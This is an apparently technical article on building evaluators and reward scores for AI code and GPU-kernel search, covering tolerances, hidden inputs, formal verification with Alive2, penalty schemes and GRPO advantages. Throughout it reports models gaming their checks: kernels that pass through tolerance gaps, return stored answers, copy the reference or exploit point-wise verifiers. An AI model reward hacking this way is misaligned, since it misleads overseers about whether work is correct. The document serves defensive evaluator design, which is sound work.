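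Hidden inputs must not make correct kernels fail. Zhang and colleagues left integers and zeros unchanged, which preserves patterns such as triangular matrices. They also ran the reference first and removed any test on which it failed or produced infinities, which was 2 tests out of 1,000. They found and dropped three problems where the reference's output never depends on the input. One reference subtracts the average of a single number from that number, which always gives zero. A kernel that returns zeros without doing the calculation is therefore correct, and no test input can reject it.

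### Specialising to shapes and to values

The hidden tests change an array's values but not its shape, because Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate to write a kernel for one shape. In another problem, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop over exactly 64 channels. Fixing the number in advance lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep intermediate results in registers, the processor's fastest storage, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. It gives correct results for any values in an array of that shape, whereas the ReLU shortcut gives wrong results whenever the array contains a negative number, even if the array has the shape the shortcut was written for.

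This rule depends on what the task guarantees about its inputs. KernelBench fixes the shape of each array but doesn't guarantee that the numbers are positive. If a kernel's input always came from an operation that can't produce negative numbers, returning it unchanged would be a sensible optimisation. Evaluator authors should therefore state the permitted values as well as the shapes.

A kernel written for one shape should also reject inputs of any other shape. One GPT-5.5 kernel adds up at most 128 terms, which is enough for the test configuration, but the reference code has a default size of 512. At that size the kernel would leave out three quarters of the terms and raise no error.

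### Wrong results within the tolerance

An evaluator can't demand that a kernel match its reference to the last digit. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while subtracting first gives 1. Evaluators therefore usually accept an output value if

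|output − reference| ≤ *a* + *r* × |reference|

where *a* is the absolute tolerance and *r* the relative tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that rounding error grows with the square root of the number of terms. Single-precision numbers near 1 are about 1.2 × 10^−7 apart, so a sum of a million terms can be off by about 0.00012, and several such steps in a row by about 0.0006. They set both tolerances to 0.001. When they lowered the tolerances to 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, mainly because the stricter limit rejected kernels that add many numbers in a different but valid order. The rejected kernels were slower than average, so excluding them made the model's kernels look faster on average.

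A tolerance that suits one operation can be useless for another. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that ended with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. The list had 16,384 entries, so a typical correct value was 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. The absolute tolerance was 0.001, about 16 times as large. An output of all zeros would have passed, and the meaningless numbers the kernel produced did pass. The kernel's measured speedup was 104.89 times.

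The tolerance should therefore reflect the size of the correct output. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel problems from NVIDIA, calibrates the tolerance for most problems by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs. It takes the absolute tolerance these runs require and adds 25%. Its evaluator also rejects outputs that contain unexpected infinities, or that consist only of zeros when the reference output does not.

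Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, compares each kernel's output with a double-precision result computed on a CPU, using a tolerance set for each combination of operation and number format. In a test on 24 kernels, this check flagged all 9 with planted bugs and passed all 15 correct ones. Nine bugs are a small sample, however. Even if the planted bugs were typical of real ones, a check that catches only 72% of bugs would still catch all nine 5% of the time.

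An average can hide an error even when the tolerance is reasonable. One KernelBench problem has a table of 32,768 × 32,768 predictions and a target of +1 or −1 for each column. The reference computes a loss for every prediction and returns the average. A kernel from Kimi K2.6 applied the targets to rows instead of columns, yet it passed all four hidden tests. Because the predictions and targets are random, the errors nearly cancel out across about a billion entries. A rough calculation puts the typical difference between the two averages at 0.00001 on the standard inputs, about a hundredth of the tolerance.

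A more structured input exposes the mistake. Half the targets are −1, and the predictions are 1 in those columns and 0 in the others. The loss for each element is max(0, 1 − prediction × target), so the correct average is 1.5, but the faulty kernel returns 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues found this kernel by having two language models read the code of 453 kernels that had passed every test and beaten the baseline. Both models flagged six, and a manual review classed four of them as reward hacks. The true number of wrong kernels is probably higher, because one model flagged eight others that Zhang and colleagues say contain incorrect algebra but stay within the tolerance.

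One of the four verdicts is debatable, though. It concerns a kernel that multiplies the numbers in each row one after another and stops when the running product has shrunk to exactly zero. All later products are then zero too, unless the row contains an infinity or an undefined value, so the kernel is correct for ordinary numbers. But its speed depends on the test values, because the product reaches zero quickly when the numbers in a row are below 1.

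### Outputs that change from run to run

Wafer's softmax kernel failed because it requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory, a small, fast memory that a group of GPU threads uses together. The chip allows only 65,536 bytes per group. The version of AMD's software in use at the time launched the kernel anyway, and it read and wrote memory it had never initialised without producing an error. Wafer's engineers became suspicious only because its running time of 0.020 milliseconds implied more arithmetic per second than the chip can do.

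They then added a repeat-run check, in which the evaluator runs the kernel several times with the same input and random seed and rejects it if any two outputs differ by even one bit. This catches the faulty kernel because the contents of the stray memory change between runs. The check needed little extra work because the evaluator already ran each kernel several times to look for timing tricks but discarded the outputs. A newer version of AMD's software will not launch the kernel at all.

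Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends a similar test for AlphaEvolve, with two runs on the same input. Two runs may miss a rare fault. If threads interfere with each other in one run out of 50, even ten runs have only an 18% chance of including a bad one.

A repeat-run check can't catch a kernel that is wrong in the same way every time, such as the ReLU shortcut. It can also reject correct kernels, because when many threads add to one total in whatever order they finish, the last digits may vary from run to run. Allowing a tolerance between runs would solve that problem but could let the softmax kernel pass again, because its meaningless outputs might differ by less than 0.001 between runs. For tasks with small outputs, it may be simpler to require kernels that give identical results every time.

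### Fixed or fresh test inputs

Google Cloud advises users of AlphaEvolve to fix the seeds of random number generators during the search and to validate the winning programs on held-out data afterwards. A fixed seed produces the same test inputs every time, so no candidate program can score higher because its inputs were easier, and an engineer can reproduce any failure.

The drawback of fixed test inputs is that an error they miss can go undetected for the whole search. A fixed set of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of inputs, and if it does, it also misses that error in every descendant that inherits it. If each version is tested on 100 fresh inputs instead, the chance that six successive versions with the error all pass is 0.99^600, or 0.24%.

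Testing each candidate on fresh inputs also gives an error more chances to go undetected. Suppose 20 candidates share an error that affects 1% of inputs, and the evaluator runs 300 tests on each. The probability that at least one candidate passes is 4.9% if they all get the same inputs, but 63% if each gets its own. The remedy is to test the winner again before accepting it, since a further 1,000 fresh inputs would miss this error only 0.004% of the time.

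Catching some exploits requires varying the inputs even within a single evaluation. Lin and colleagues saw agents write kernels that calculated correctly the first time and later returned a stored answer or skipped the mathematics. A stored answer remains correct if every trial uses the same input, so SOL-ExecBench runs several correctness trials with randomised inputs.

An evaluator can avoid much of the conflict by timing all candidates on the same fixed inputs, which keeps the comparison fair, and checking their correctness on fresh ones. KernelBench-Verified similarly uses its altered inputs only to decide whether a kernel is correct. If the tolerance is wide enough, a correct candidate passes whatever the seed, so fresh inputs add no noise to its result. But if a correct kernel exceeds the tolerance on one input in 1,000, a check with 100 fresh inputs will wrongly reject it 9.5% of the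 time.

A good compromise is for the evaluator to pick a new random seed after receiving the candidate, hide it from the generator and record it so that engineers can repeat the test. If the seed were predictable, the generator could look for a version that happens to pass, as participants could in the ECDSA.Fail contest.

Rinard's system uses logged seeds to check repairs. It tests Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote, by running random sequences of machine instructions on a real processor and comparing the results with Axon's formal model of that processor. Each batch of sequences has a new seed, and when a test fails, the system stores the seed with the failure. A repair agent's fix must then work on both the old batch and a new one. A fix that merely recognised the failing sequences would be unlikely to pass on the new batch.

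In the first half hour, 6,760 of 8,200 test programs failed. After five repairs, none of 4,600 new programs failed, so the failure rate for programs of this kind is below about 0.07% with 95% confidence.

### Conditions that must hold everywhere

In mathematical searches, a candidate often has to satisfy a condition at infinitely many points. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited "leaky" verifiers. Some verifiers were leaky because they checked a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at separate points.

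For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10π*x*) passes because it is zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere between them, falling as low as −1. Random points would expose this function immediately, but they would probably miss a function with one narrow dip, just as random tests miss a rare error in a program.

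A bound on a function's slope can prove that the function is never negative, even between the checked points. If the slope stays between −10 and 10 and the checked points are 0.001 apart, every point is within 0.0005 of a checked one. The function can fall by at most 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005 over that distance, so if it is at least 0.005 at every checked point, it can't be negative anywhere. Another solution is to allow only functions that are constant on each of a finite number of intervals, so that checking one point in each interval is enough.

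Georgiev and colleagues also used proofs to extend what the tests had shown. In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to write a program to build a certain set of points for any prime number in a large class, but the evaluator could score it only on a finite list of primes. For a three-dimensional construction, the AI system Deep Think derived a formula for the size of the set. AlphaProof, another AI system, then turned the argument into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The four-dimensional version was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked that proof by hand.

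### Proving that two pieces of compiler code agree

A tool can produce such a proof automatically for short pieces of compiler code. LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software, translates programs into an intermediate language and optimises them there before generating machine code. A program called Alive2 turns the versions of a function in this language before and after a change into logical formulas, and a solver looks for an input on which the new version does something the original did not allow. If the solver finds one, Alive2 reports it as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the change is correct for every input, within the limits of Alive2's model.

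*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that shifts the number 4 to the right by *x* binary places and keeps only the last bit. In binary, 4 is 100, so the last bit is 1 only when *x* is 2. The compiler can therefore replace both steps with the test "*x* = 2".

The two versions differ when an 8-bit number is shifted by 8 or more places. LLVM leaves the result of such a shift undefined, while the new version returns "false". This change is allowed because any result is acceptable where the original's is undefined. The reverse change would not be allowed, since it would replace a definite answer with an undefined one. Alive2 therefore proves refinement rather than equivalence, which means that the new version behaves as the original did wherever the original was well defined.

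Proof is most valuable for errors that random tests would almost never find. Suppose a compiler assumes that the absolute value of a 32-bit integer is never negative. In arithmetic that wraps around, this is false for exactly one number, −2,147,483,648, whose absolute value doesn't fit into 32 bits. A run of a million random tests would miss it 99.98% of the time, but a solver can find it from the formulas.

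Such gaps between testing and proof also occur in code from language models. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues) reports that LLM-Vectorizer, an earlier system that rewrites loops to process several values at once, produced many rewrites that passed input-output tests but that formal verification showed were not equivalent to the original code. The verifier Alive2 proved 38% of LLM-Vectorizer's attempts correct. Some of the other 62% may also be correct, because a solver can fail to reach an answer.

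### Training a model with a verifier

Fang and colleagues used Alive2 to train a language model with 3 billion parameters to imitate and then improve on InstCombine, the part of LLVM that replaces short instruction sequences with simpler ones. They trained it on 34,190 functions from the test suites of two compilers, with InstCombine's version of each function as the reference answer.

In the main stage of training for correctness, the score for an answer was

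score = *t* × (1 + *a* × (1 + *m*)) + *b*

Here *t* is 1 if the answer has the required format, *a* is 1 if Alive2 verifies it, and *m* is 1 if it matches the reference exactly; otherwise each is 0. The last term, *b*, measures how similar the text is to the reference, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer that is 90% similar scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and a verified answer that is 60% similar scores 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. An exact match scores 4. The model also learned to predict Alive2's error messages for its own mistakes. A final stage dropped the reference answers and rewarded estimated speed, but only for code that Alive2 had verified.

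Before training, 73.2% of the model's answers on 4,386 new functions passed verification, but most of these were copies of the input, and only 1.2% of the functions became faster. After training, 89.9% passed and only 1.5% were copies. The estimated speedup over unoptimised code was 2.30 times, close to InstCombine's 2.39. The model's code was better than InstCombine's for 20.1% of the functions and worse for 22.6%.

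The verifier was still necessary after training. Another 5.4% of the trained model's answers, or 237 functions, were valid code that an ordinary compiler would have accepted but that behaved differently from the original. Fang and colleagues keep the original code whenever verification fails or is inconclusive, so the user may lose a speedup but doesn't receive the faulty code.

### Time limits, loops and the cost of proof

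A check can be inconclusive because the solver runs out of time or because the code uses an LLVM feature that Alive2 doesn't support. An inconclusive result doesn't show whether the code is correct, so an evaluator that needs a guarantee has to treat it as a failure. Only 1.5% of the trained model's answers were inconclusive, but Fang and colleagues had left out long functions and those for which Alive2 could not verify InstCombine's own version. The share would probably be higher on a less selective set of programs.

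Alive2 checks only a limited number of passes through a loop, so it can miss a difference that first appears in a later pass. Fang and colleagues found a couple of functions for which Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably for this reason. InstCombine rarely changes loops in complicated ways, but this limit would affect a search for faster loops much more often.

Checking short functions can take little computing time. Fang and colleagues estimate that running the trained model on the full test set takes 9 to 12 hours on one graphics card, or 7 to 10 seconds per function. Most of that time is probably spent generating the code. A timeout limits the time spent on hard cases. If 1.5% of checks reach a 60-second limit, they add less than a second to the average.

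Floating-point kernels are poorly suited to this kind of proof. A verifier that required identical results would reject a kernel for adding numbers in a different order, so the verifier would have to prove a bound on the rounding error instead, which is harder.

### What a correct proof can miss

Like replaying a circuit, a successful Alive2 check covers one output, not the compiler that produced it. This matters when the candidate is itself a new optimisation rule. Xu and colleagues had four language models add missing rules to InstCombine in 19 tasks, with three attempts per task. They then generated 18,673 test programs by altering the developers' tests and used Alive2 to check how the new rules rewrote them. Neither the human developers' rules nor Claude Sonnet 4.6's produced any incorrect rewrites. Gemini 3 Flash's rules produced some in 4 tasks, GPT-5.4's in 5 and GPT-5.4 mini's in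 7.

Xu and colleagues also found that LLVM's ordinary tests reject some good code, because they compare the output with an expected text. One test program adds eight copies of a one-bit number. One-bit arithmetic keeps only whether a total is odd or even, and this total is always even, so the answer is always 0. Some agents' rules replaced the sum with 0, but they failed the test because the expected text contained a longer calculation. LLVM's developers later merged a change from Xu and colleagues that fixed the problem.

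A proof also depends on its description of the world outside the program. Axon, the compiler that Rinard tested, comes with machine-checked proofs that its translation preserves the meaning of every program, but 82% of the first test programs exposed a mismatch between the formal model and the real machine. Some of the errors were in the code that prints instructions as text, which the proofs do not cover. For certain instructions, this code always printed the same register, whatever register the compiler had chosen. Another error was in the model of the processor, which compared floating-point numbers as if their bits were integers. This reverses the order of negative numbers, so the proofs were valid but described a processor that behaves differently from the real one.

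Axon's method of checking optimisations suits code from language models. Each optimisation must come with a certificate, a step-by-step argument that the new program does only what the old one could do. A checker that has been proved correct tests 31 conditions and discards the optimisation if any fails. So if the processor model is accurate, a faulty optimisation can't produce a wrong program.

The drawback is that the checker sometimes rejects valid work. In the main round of tests, Rinard's repair agents made 13 fixes to stop unnecessary rejections. Of these, 7 were to the checker, and each of those 7 also required changes to the checker's proof. The largest took 79 minutes and cost about $44 in model usage.

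## How to score an invalid candidate

When a test or proof shows that a candidate is wrong, the evaluator can either discard it or keep it with a *penalty score*, a bad score that ranks it low. Axon's checker discards faulty optimisations, which suits a compiler because its users need a correct program or none at all. A search may benefit from keeping the failed candidate, since a nearly correct program can be a good starting point for a correct one.

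The table shows four common options. Under all of them, a valid candidate gets its performance score *p*, where higher is better. The violation *v* is how badly an invalid candidate fails, for example the share of tests it does not pass.

| Option | Score of an invalid candidate |
|---|---|
| Discard | None, and the candidate can't become a parent |
| Flat penalty | −*K*, the same large negative number for every failure |
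| Graded penalty | *p* − *w* × *v*, with a weight *w* that the user chooses |
| Validity first | Below every valid score, and lower the larger *v* is |

Engineers faced this choice long before language models wrote code, when they used evolutionary search to design things that must not break, such as beams and pressure vessels. Coello Coello (2002) surveys their methods in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*. In that literature, discarding invalid candidates is called the "death penalty", and a penalty whose weights stay fixed throughout a run is called "static".

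### Starting far from a valid program

Discarding failures works well if the search starts from a working program. The search then always has a valid parent to return to, and a failed candidate wastes only the time spent generating and testing it.

Giving every invalid candidate the same score works badly if the search starts with nothing valid. Suppose a valid program needs five parts to be right, and each attempt at a part succeeds one time in ten. If the score doesn't reflect partial progress, the search may have to get all five right at once, which happens once in 100,000 attempts. If the score rises with every working part, the search can keep a partly working program and fix the next part, which takes about ten attempts per part, or 50 in total.

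A flat penalty of −*K* doesn't solve this problem, because a program that fails one test gets the same score as a program that does nothing. Failed programs stay available as parents, but the search can only pick among them at random. The size of *K* matters a great deal to algorithms that average scores, such as reinforcement learning, but not to a search that only ranks candidates, as long as −*K* is below every valid score.

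Grading failures too coarsely can have the same effect as a flat penalty. Coello Coello describes a method by Kuri Morales that scores an invalid solution by the number of constraints it satisfies. On one problem, the first generation contained no valid solutions and its members had nearly equal scores, so Kuri Morales had to run another evolutionary search to produce a better starting population. Counting passed tests has the same weakness when tests tend to fail together. A kernel with one wrong index may fail all five tests, as an empty kernel would.

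Coello Coello reports a guideline that penalties based on the distance from validity work better than those that only count broken constraints. An evaluator that replays circuits can easily measure this distance by counting missing gates. An output that drops one gate out of 1,000 is invalid, but it is much closer to a valid output than an empty circuit is.

### The weight of a failed test

A graded penalty gives the search a direction, but it also puts a price on being wrong, and a fast enough program can pay it. Suppose the score is the speedup minus *w* times the share of failed tests. A valid candidate has a speedup of 1.2. Another passes four of five tests and has a speedup of 3.0, so its violation is 0.2. With *w* = 5, the invalid candidate scores

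3.0 − 5 × 0.2 = 2.0

and beats the valid one, which scores 1.2. For the valid candidate to win, 3.0 − 0.2*w* must be less than 1.2, so *w* must exceed 9.

A weight of 10 would be enough here, but not for a kernel like the one that returned its input and measured 374 times as fast as the baseline. If it failed one test in five, *w* would have to exceed 1,864. In general, *w* must be greater than the difference in speedup divided by the violation:

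| False speedup | Smallest safe *w* if 1 test in 5 fails | If 1 test in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 180 |
| 374 | 1,864 | 37,280 |

The last column shows that more thorough testing can make a safe weight unsafe. If an engineer adds 95 tests that the faulty kernel happens to pass, its violation falls from 0.2 to 0.01.

A safe weight is hard to choose in advance because a program that skips its work can appear almost arbitrarily fast. Capping the speedup helps. If no candidate can get credit for more than 3 times the baseline's speed, and the suite has 100 tests, a weight of 300 keeps every invalid candidate below every valid one.

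Very large weights can make the search settle on a poor valid design. Deb (2000), in *An efficient constraint handling method for genetic algorithms*, tried several weights on the standard engineering problem of designing the cheapest welded beam that satisfies five constraints. With a weight of 1, 13 of 50 runs found no valid design in about 40,000 evaluations, and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With larger weights, all 50 runs found valid designs, but the best one usually cost over 50% more than the best known design. The first valid design scored so much better than the invalid ones that the population converged on it before the search could find other valid designs.

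This early convergence can happen under any rule that ranks all valid candidates above all invalid ones, including a hard gate. Deb's remedy is to compare the objective values of two valid designs only if the designs are similar, so that different kinds of design can survive. AlphaEvolve's separate populations serve the same purpose.

### How STOKE trades correctness for speed

STOKE, an optimiser for short pieces of machine code, uses a graded penalty on purpose. It involves no language model and works by making random changes to instructions. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, define the quantity it minimises as

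cost = correctness term + speed term

To compute the correctness term of its cost function, STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the original program's, with extra penalties for crashes and for reading undefined data. If no bits differ, a solver tries to prove the two programs equivalent, and any counterexample it finds becomes a new test. The speed term is an estimate based on how long each instruction takes. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) writes the same cost function with an explicit weight on each term.

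If time and errors are weighted equally, a change that saves 12 units of time but gets 8 bits wrong lowers the cost function by 4, so STOKE accepts it. Schkufza and colleagues intend this, because the search sometimes reaches a faster correct program by passing through incorrect ones. The result is still safe, since STOKE returns the program with the lowest value among those that satisfy all the hard constraints.

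An evaluator for a language model can make the same separation by using a graded score to choose parents and a hard gate to choose the winner. However, exploits may crowd out other programs before the gate is applied. In the worst AdaEvolve run on transaction scheduling, a final gate would have rejected the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs.

STOKE reduces this risk by searching in two phases. The first starts from random instructions and minimises the correctness term alone, so a fast wrong program has no advantage over a slow one. The second starts from correct programs and uses both the correctness and speed terms. An early version without separate phases rarely produced code as good as an expert's. With them, STOKE found a version of a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library that was 1.6 times as fast as the gcc compiler's fully optimised output and slightly faster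 than the expert code.

The first phase depended heavily on how the correctness term scored failures. Initially, a program that computed the right value but left it in the wrong register could get the maximum penalty. Schkufza and colleagues changed this to a small fixed penalty. On the multiplication routine, the search then reached a cost of zero, while the stricter version did only slightly better than random search in the same time.

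Partial credit can also mislead a search. One of their examples is a function that rounds a number up to the next power of two. In binary, a power of two has a single 1, so a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. For 64-bit numbers, it gets 98.4% of the bits right, yet it contains nothing the search can build on. A few trivial programs, such as one that returns zero and one that returns its input, are worth scoring before a search starts. If any of them scores well, the grading needs to change.

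### Validity first, performance second

Deb's own method avoids the weight altogether by comparing candidates in pairs:

- A valid candidate beats an invalid one.
- Between two valid candidates, the one with better performance wins.
- Between two invalid candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

None of these comparisons adds performance to violation, so there is no need to choose a weight between them. Deb also gives an equivalent formula for a cost that the search minimises. A valid solution keeps its own cost, and an invalid one gets the cost of the worst valid solution in the population plus its own total violation. If the population contains no valid solution, each solution's cost is just its total violation.

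These rules don't use the performance of invalid candidates. Deb compared them with an earlier method by Powell and Skolnick, which also ranks every valid solution above every invalid one but takes performance into account when comparing two invalid ones. On a problem where only about 0.7% of the search space was valid, 11 of 50 runs of the earlier method, with a penalty weight of 1, never found a valid solution, while all 50 runs with Deb's rules did. In one failed run, the population had gathered around a point with excellent performance outside the valid region. In a search for faster code, the equivalent would be a population of fast programs that skip the work. The evaluator should therefore leave speed out of the score until a candidate is valid, and it can save time by not measuring the speed of invalid candidates.

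For kernels, a validity-first score can be as simple as this:

- If the candidate passes every test, the score is its speedup.
- If it runs but fails some tests, the score is minus the share of tests it fails.
- If it doesn't compile, the score is −2.

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Passes all tests, speedup 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Passes all tests, speedup 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Passes 4 of 5 tests, speedup 3.0 | −0.2 |
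| Passes 1 of 5 tests, speedup 374 | −0.8 |
| Doesn't compile | −2 |

Speedups are always positive, so no invalid candidate can outrank a valid one, however fast it appears. If the performance score is negative latency, valid scores are negative too, so the penalties have to start below the lowest valid score. A time limit can set this floor. Suppose the evaluator stops any program after 1,000 milliseconds and treats it as a failure. Every valid candidate then scores −1,000 or higher, and a candidate that fails one test in five can get −1,000.2. Deb's formula uses the worst valid solution found so far as the floor, but this changes during the search, so a fixed floor is easier to use with a database of stored scores.

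In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used this kind of ordering with AlphaEvolve. In one problem, a candidate was a rule for turning one grid of symbols into another, and applying the rule twice had to restore the original grid. Rules that broke this condition got a very low score. The other rules' scores depended mainly on how often they produced the mathematical property Bérczi was looking for, with secondary measures to break ties.

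In another of Bérczi's problems, a program had to reconstruct a network from a set of copies, each with a different node missing. The main score was the share of copies that the reconstruction reproduced. Early programs did so poorly on this measure that it could not guide the search. Bérczi therefore used a weighted sum that added smaller credits, for example for the right number of connections, and gave the main score enough weight that the credits could not outweigh an improvement in it. For a network with 26 nodes, the main score changes in steps of at least 1/26. If the credits can add at most 0.01 in total, a main weight above 0.26 ensures that one more correct copy always outweighs them. After about two days, AlphaEvolve had a program that reconstructed all 1,420 test networks of one type.

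### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

Google's documentation for AlphaEvolve recommends several of these options, sometimes for the same candidate. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* divides tests into three tiers and sets a different penalty for each of the first two. The first tier, validation, checks for problems such as syntax errors and breaches of security rules. If a candidate fails, the evaluator skips the other tiers and returns a flat penalty such as −1e12. In the second tier, verification, the evaluator uses the share of functional tests passed to calculate a graded penalty.

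The advice conflicts at the second tier, on code that runs but gives wrong results. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells users to keep correctness as "a hard gate, not part of the reward function". Its *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, because they guide the search better than a pass-or-fail result. A program that passes four of five tests should get 0.8 rather than "None", because AlphaEvolve ignores programs scored "None". But the same page suggests a penalty of −10,000 or −100,000 for failed verification, to prevent reward hacking.

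On a third page, *Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud warns that if the objective is the score minus *w* times a soft penalty, AlphaEvolve may get a higher total by ignoring the constraint. The page advises users to raise *w* substantially and, if that doesn't work, to state in the task description that solutions that violate the constraint are invalid whatever their score.

A validity-first score reconciles most of this advice, because it works as a hard gate and still grades the failures. But users can't simply copy the 0.8 that an invalid program gets in Google's example. A valid kernel that runs at 0.7 times the baseline's speed would score 0.7 and rank below that program. The problem is worse when the score is based on latency. In another of Google's examples, a program that takes 120 milliseconds scores −120, so an invalid program with a score of 0.8 would beat every valid one.

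Zero scores may cause a similar problem, although this is an inference from Google's documentation, which doesn't mention it. When a candidate fails validation, the evaluator is supposed to return the flat penalty "alongside zero-valued performance scores". Users enter latency as a negative number, so zero is the best possible value. If the evaluator returns several metrics, the database keeps the best program for each and draws parents from among these programs. A program that doesn't compile could therefore have the best latency score and keep being selected as a parent.

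AlphaEvolve may well prevent this, since Google also says that the system ignores programs with very low scores, such as −10,000. To avoid relying on that, users can give a failed candidate the worst value on every metric, for example −1e12 for latency as well as for the overall score. They can also submit a deliberately broken program at the start of a run and check whether AlphaEvolve uses it as a parent.

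### Failure scores in reinforcement learning

A penalty of −1e12 is harmless in a search that only ranks candidates, but it would ruin most reinforcement learning. The scores determine how strongly training changes the model, so the distances between them matter as well as their order.

In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same task. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

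advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. Take a group of eight kernels in which six fail and two are valid, with scores of 1 and 3. The advantages depend on the score for failure:

| Score for failure | Each failed kernel | Valid kernel scoring 1 | Valid kernel scoring 3 |
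|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| −10 | −0.575 | 1.533 | 1.916 |
| −1,000 | −0.577 | 1.730 | 1.734 |

If failures score 0, the better of the two valid kernels gets five times the advantage of the other, so the model learns to prefer fast code. If failures score −1,000, the two advantages are almost equal, so the model still learns to write valid kernels but learns almost nothing about which valid kernels are better.

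Dividing by the standard deviation also has a striking effect when only one answer earns a reward. If seven of eight answers score 0 and one scores *r*, the mean is *r*/8 and the standard deviation is *r*√7/8. The advantage of the single success is therefore

(*r* − *r*/8) / (*r*√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The value of *r* cancels out, so a reward of 0.1 has the same effect as a reward of 374. If the one successful answer is a hack, training reinforces it as strongly as it would an excellent kernel, and capping the speedup makes no difference. If all eight answers fail with the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

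*Dr. Kernel* avoids the cancellation by comparing each answer with the average of the others and not dividing by the standard deviation. It gives a correct kernel 1 point plus its speedup, up to a limit of 3. In a single-turn version of this scheme, a lone honest kernel at baseline speed would get an advantage of 2. The limit would reduce the advantage of a lone hack with a false speedup of 374 from 375 to 4. A huge penalty for failure would still do damage, because the advantage the valid kernels share would be much larger than the difference between them. With failures at −1,000, the two valid kernels in the table would have advantages of about 858 and 860.

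### Rewarded copies in a weak model

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, ran into the problem of the single rewarded hack. They trained models to write GPU kernels in the programming language CUDA, using this score:

score = 0.3 + speedup for a correct kernel, and 0 otherwise

In early experiments with a small 7-billion-parameter model, Baronio and colleagues often saw it copy the PyTorch reference implementation instead of writing a kernel. Sometimes it wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. A copy is correct and runs at the reference's speed, so it scores about 1.3. They think these hacks were probably the only answers with a positive score, and that normalisation then reinforced them disproportionately. They used groups of 16, where the only rewarded answer in a group has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9.

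They switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters and gave a score of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations or fallback code. The calculation above shows why a stronger model helps. Suppose seven of eight answers are honest kernels that score 1.5, and one is a copy that scores 1.3. The copy's advantage is −2.65, so training discourages the same answer it would have reinforced in a group of failures. The rules are still necessary for tasks on which even the stronger model fails.

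Normalisation also magnifies small rewards for partial success. If no answer in a group is correct, a tiny reward for compiling is the only difference between the answers' scores, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same effect as a large reward. This probably explains what happened when Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels that merely compiled or ran. The model began to produce kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct.

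Without partial credit, however, nearly correct kernels scored 0. Baronio and colleagues observed that many needed only a syntax fix to work, and that training discouraged the model from writing them. They let the model revise each kernel over several turns and gave every turn credit for the turns after it. A turn's reward is its own score, plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, plus 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. If a broken kernel leads to a correct one that scores 1.5, the broken kernel earns 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. The model can't get this credit by writing code that only compiles, because the credit comes from a later kernel that works. It also gains nothing by failing on purpose, since the first kernel would have earned 2.1 if it had scored 1.5 too.

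With 16 attempts of eight turns each, the model trained this way solved 82% of 100 new tasks, the same share as a version trained on single turns. Its average best speedup was higher, at 1.10 compared with 0.85. When both models had 128 single-turn attempts instead, the version trained on single turns produced slightly faster code.

### Correct kernels that hardly help

Any reward for correctness also encourages caution. Adding the same number to all scores in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, so a bonus of 0.3 for correct kernels is equivalent to a penalty of 0.3 for failures. A larger bonus reduces the relative effect of speed.

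Suppose the model can either make a trivial change that is certain to be correct and leaves the speed at 1.0, or try an ambitious rewrite that reaches 1.5 if it works. The rewrite has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is above a certain level:

| Scoring rule | Trivial change | Successful rewrite | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup only, failure scores 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 67% |
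| Bonus of 0.3, failure scores 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 72% |
| Bonus of 1, failure scores 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Speedup only, failure scores −1,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 99.95% |

Baronio and colleagues' experiments partly fit this pattern. With a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on correctness and explored less for speed, and its reward levelled off and then fell. But the reward also levelled off with no bonus, perhaps because the model had too little incentive to get kernels right. Baronio and colleagues chose a bonus of 0.3 after small-scale trials, so the best value may differ for other models and tasks.

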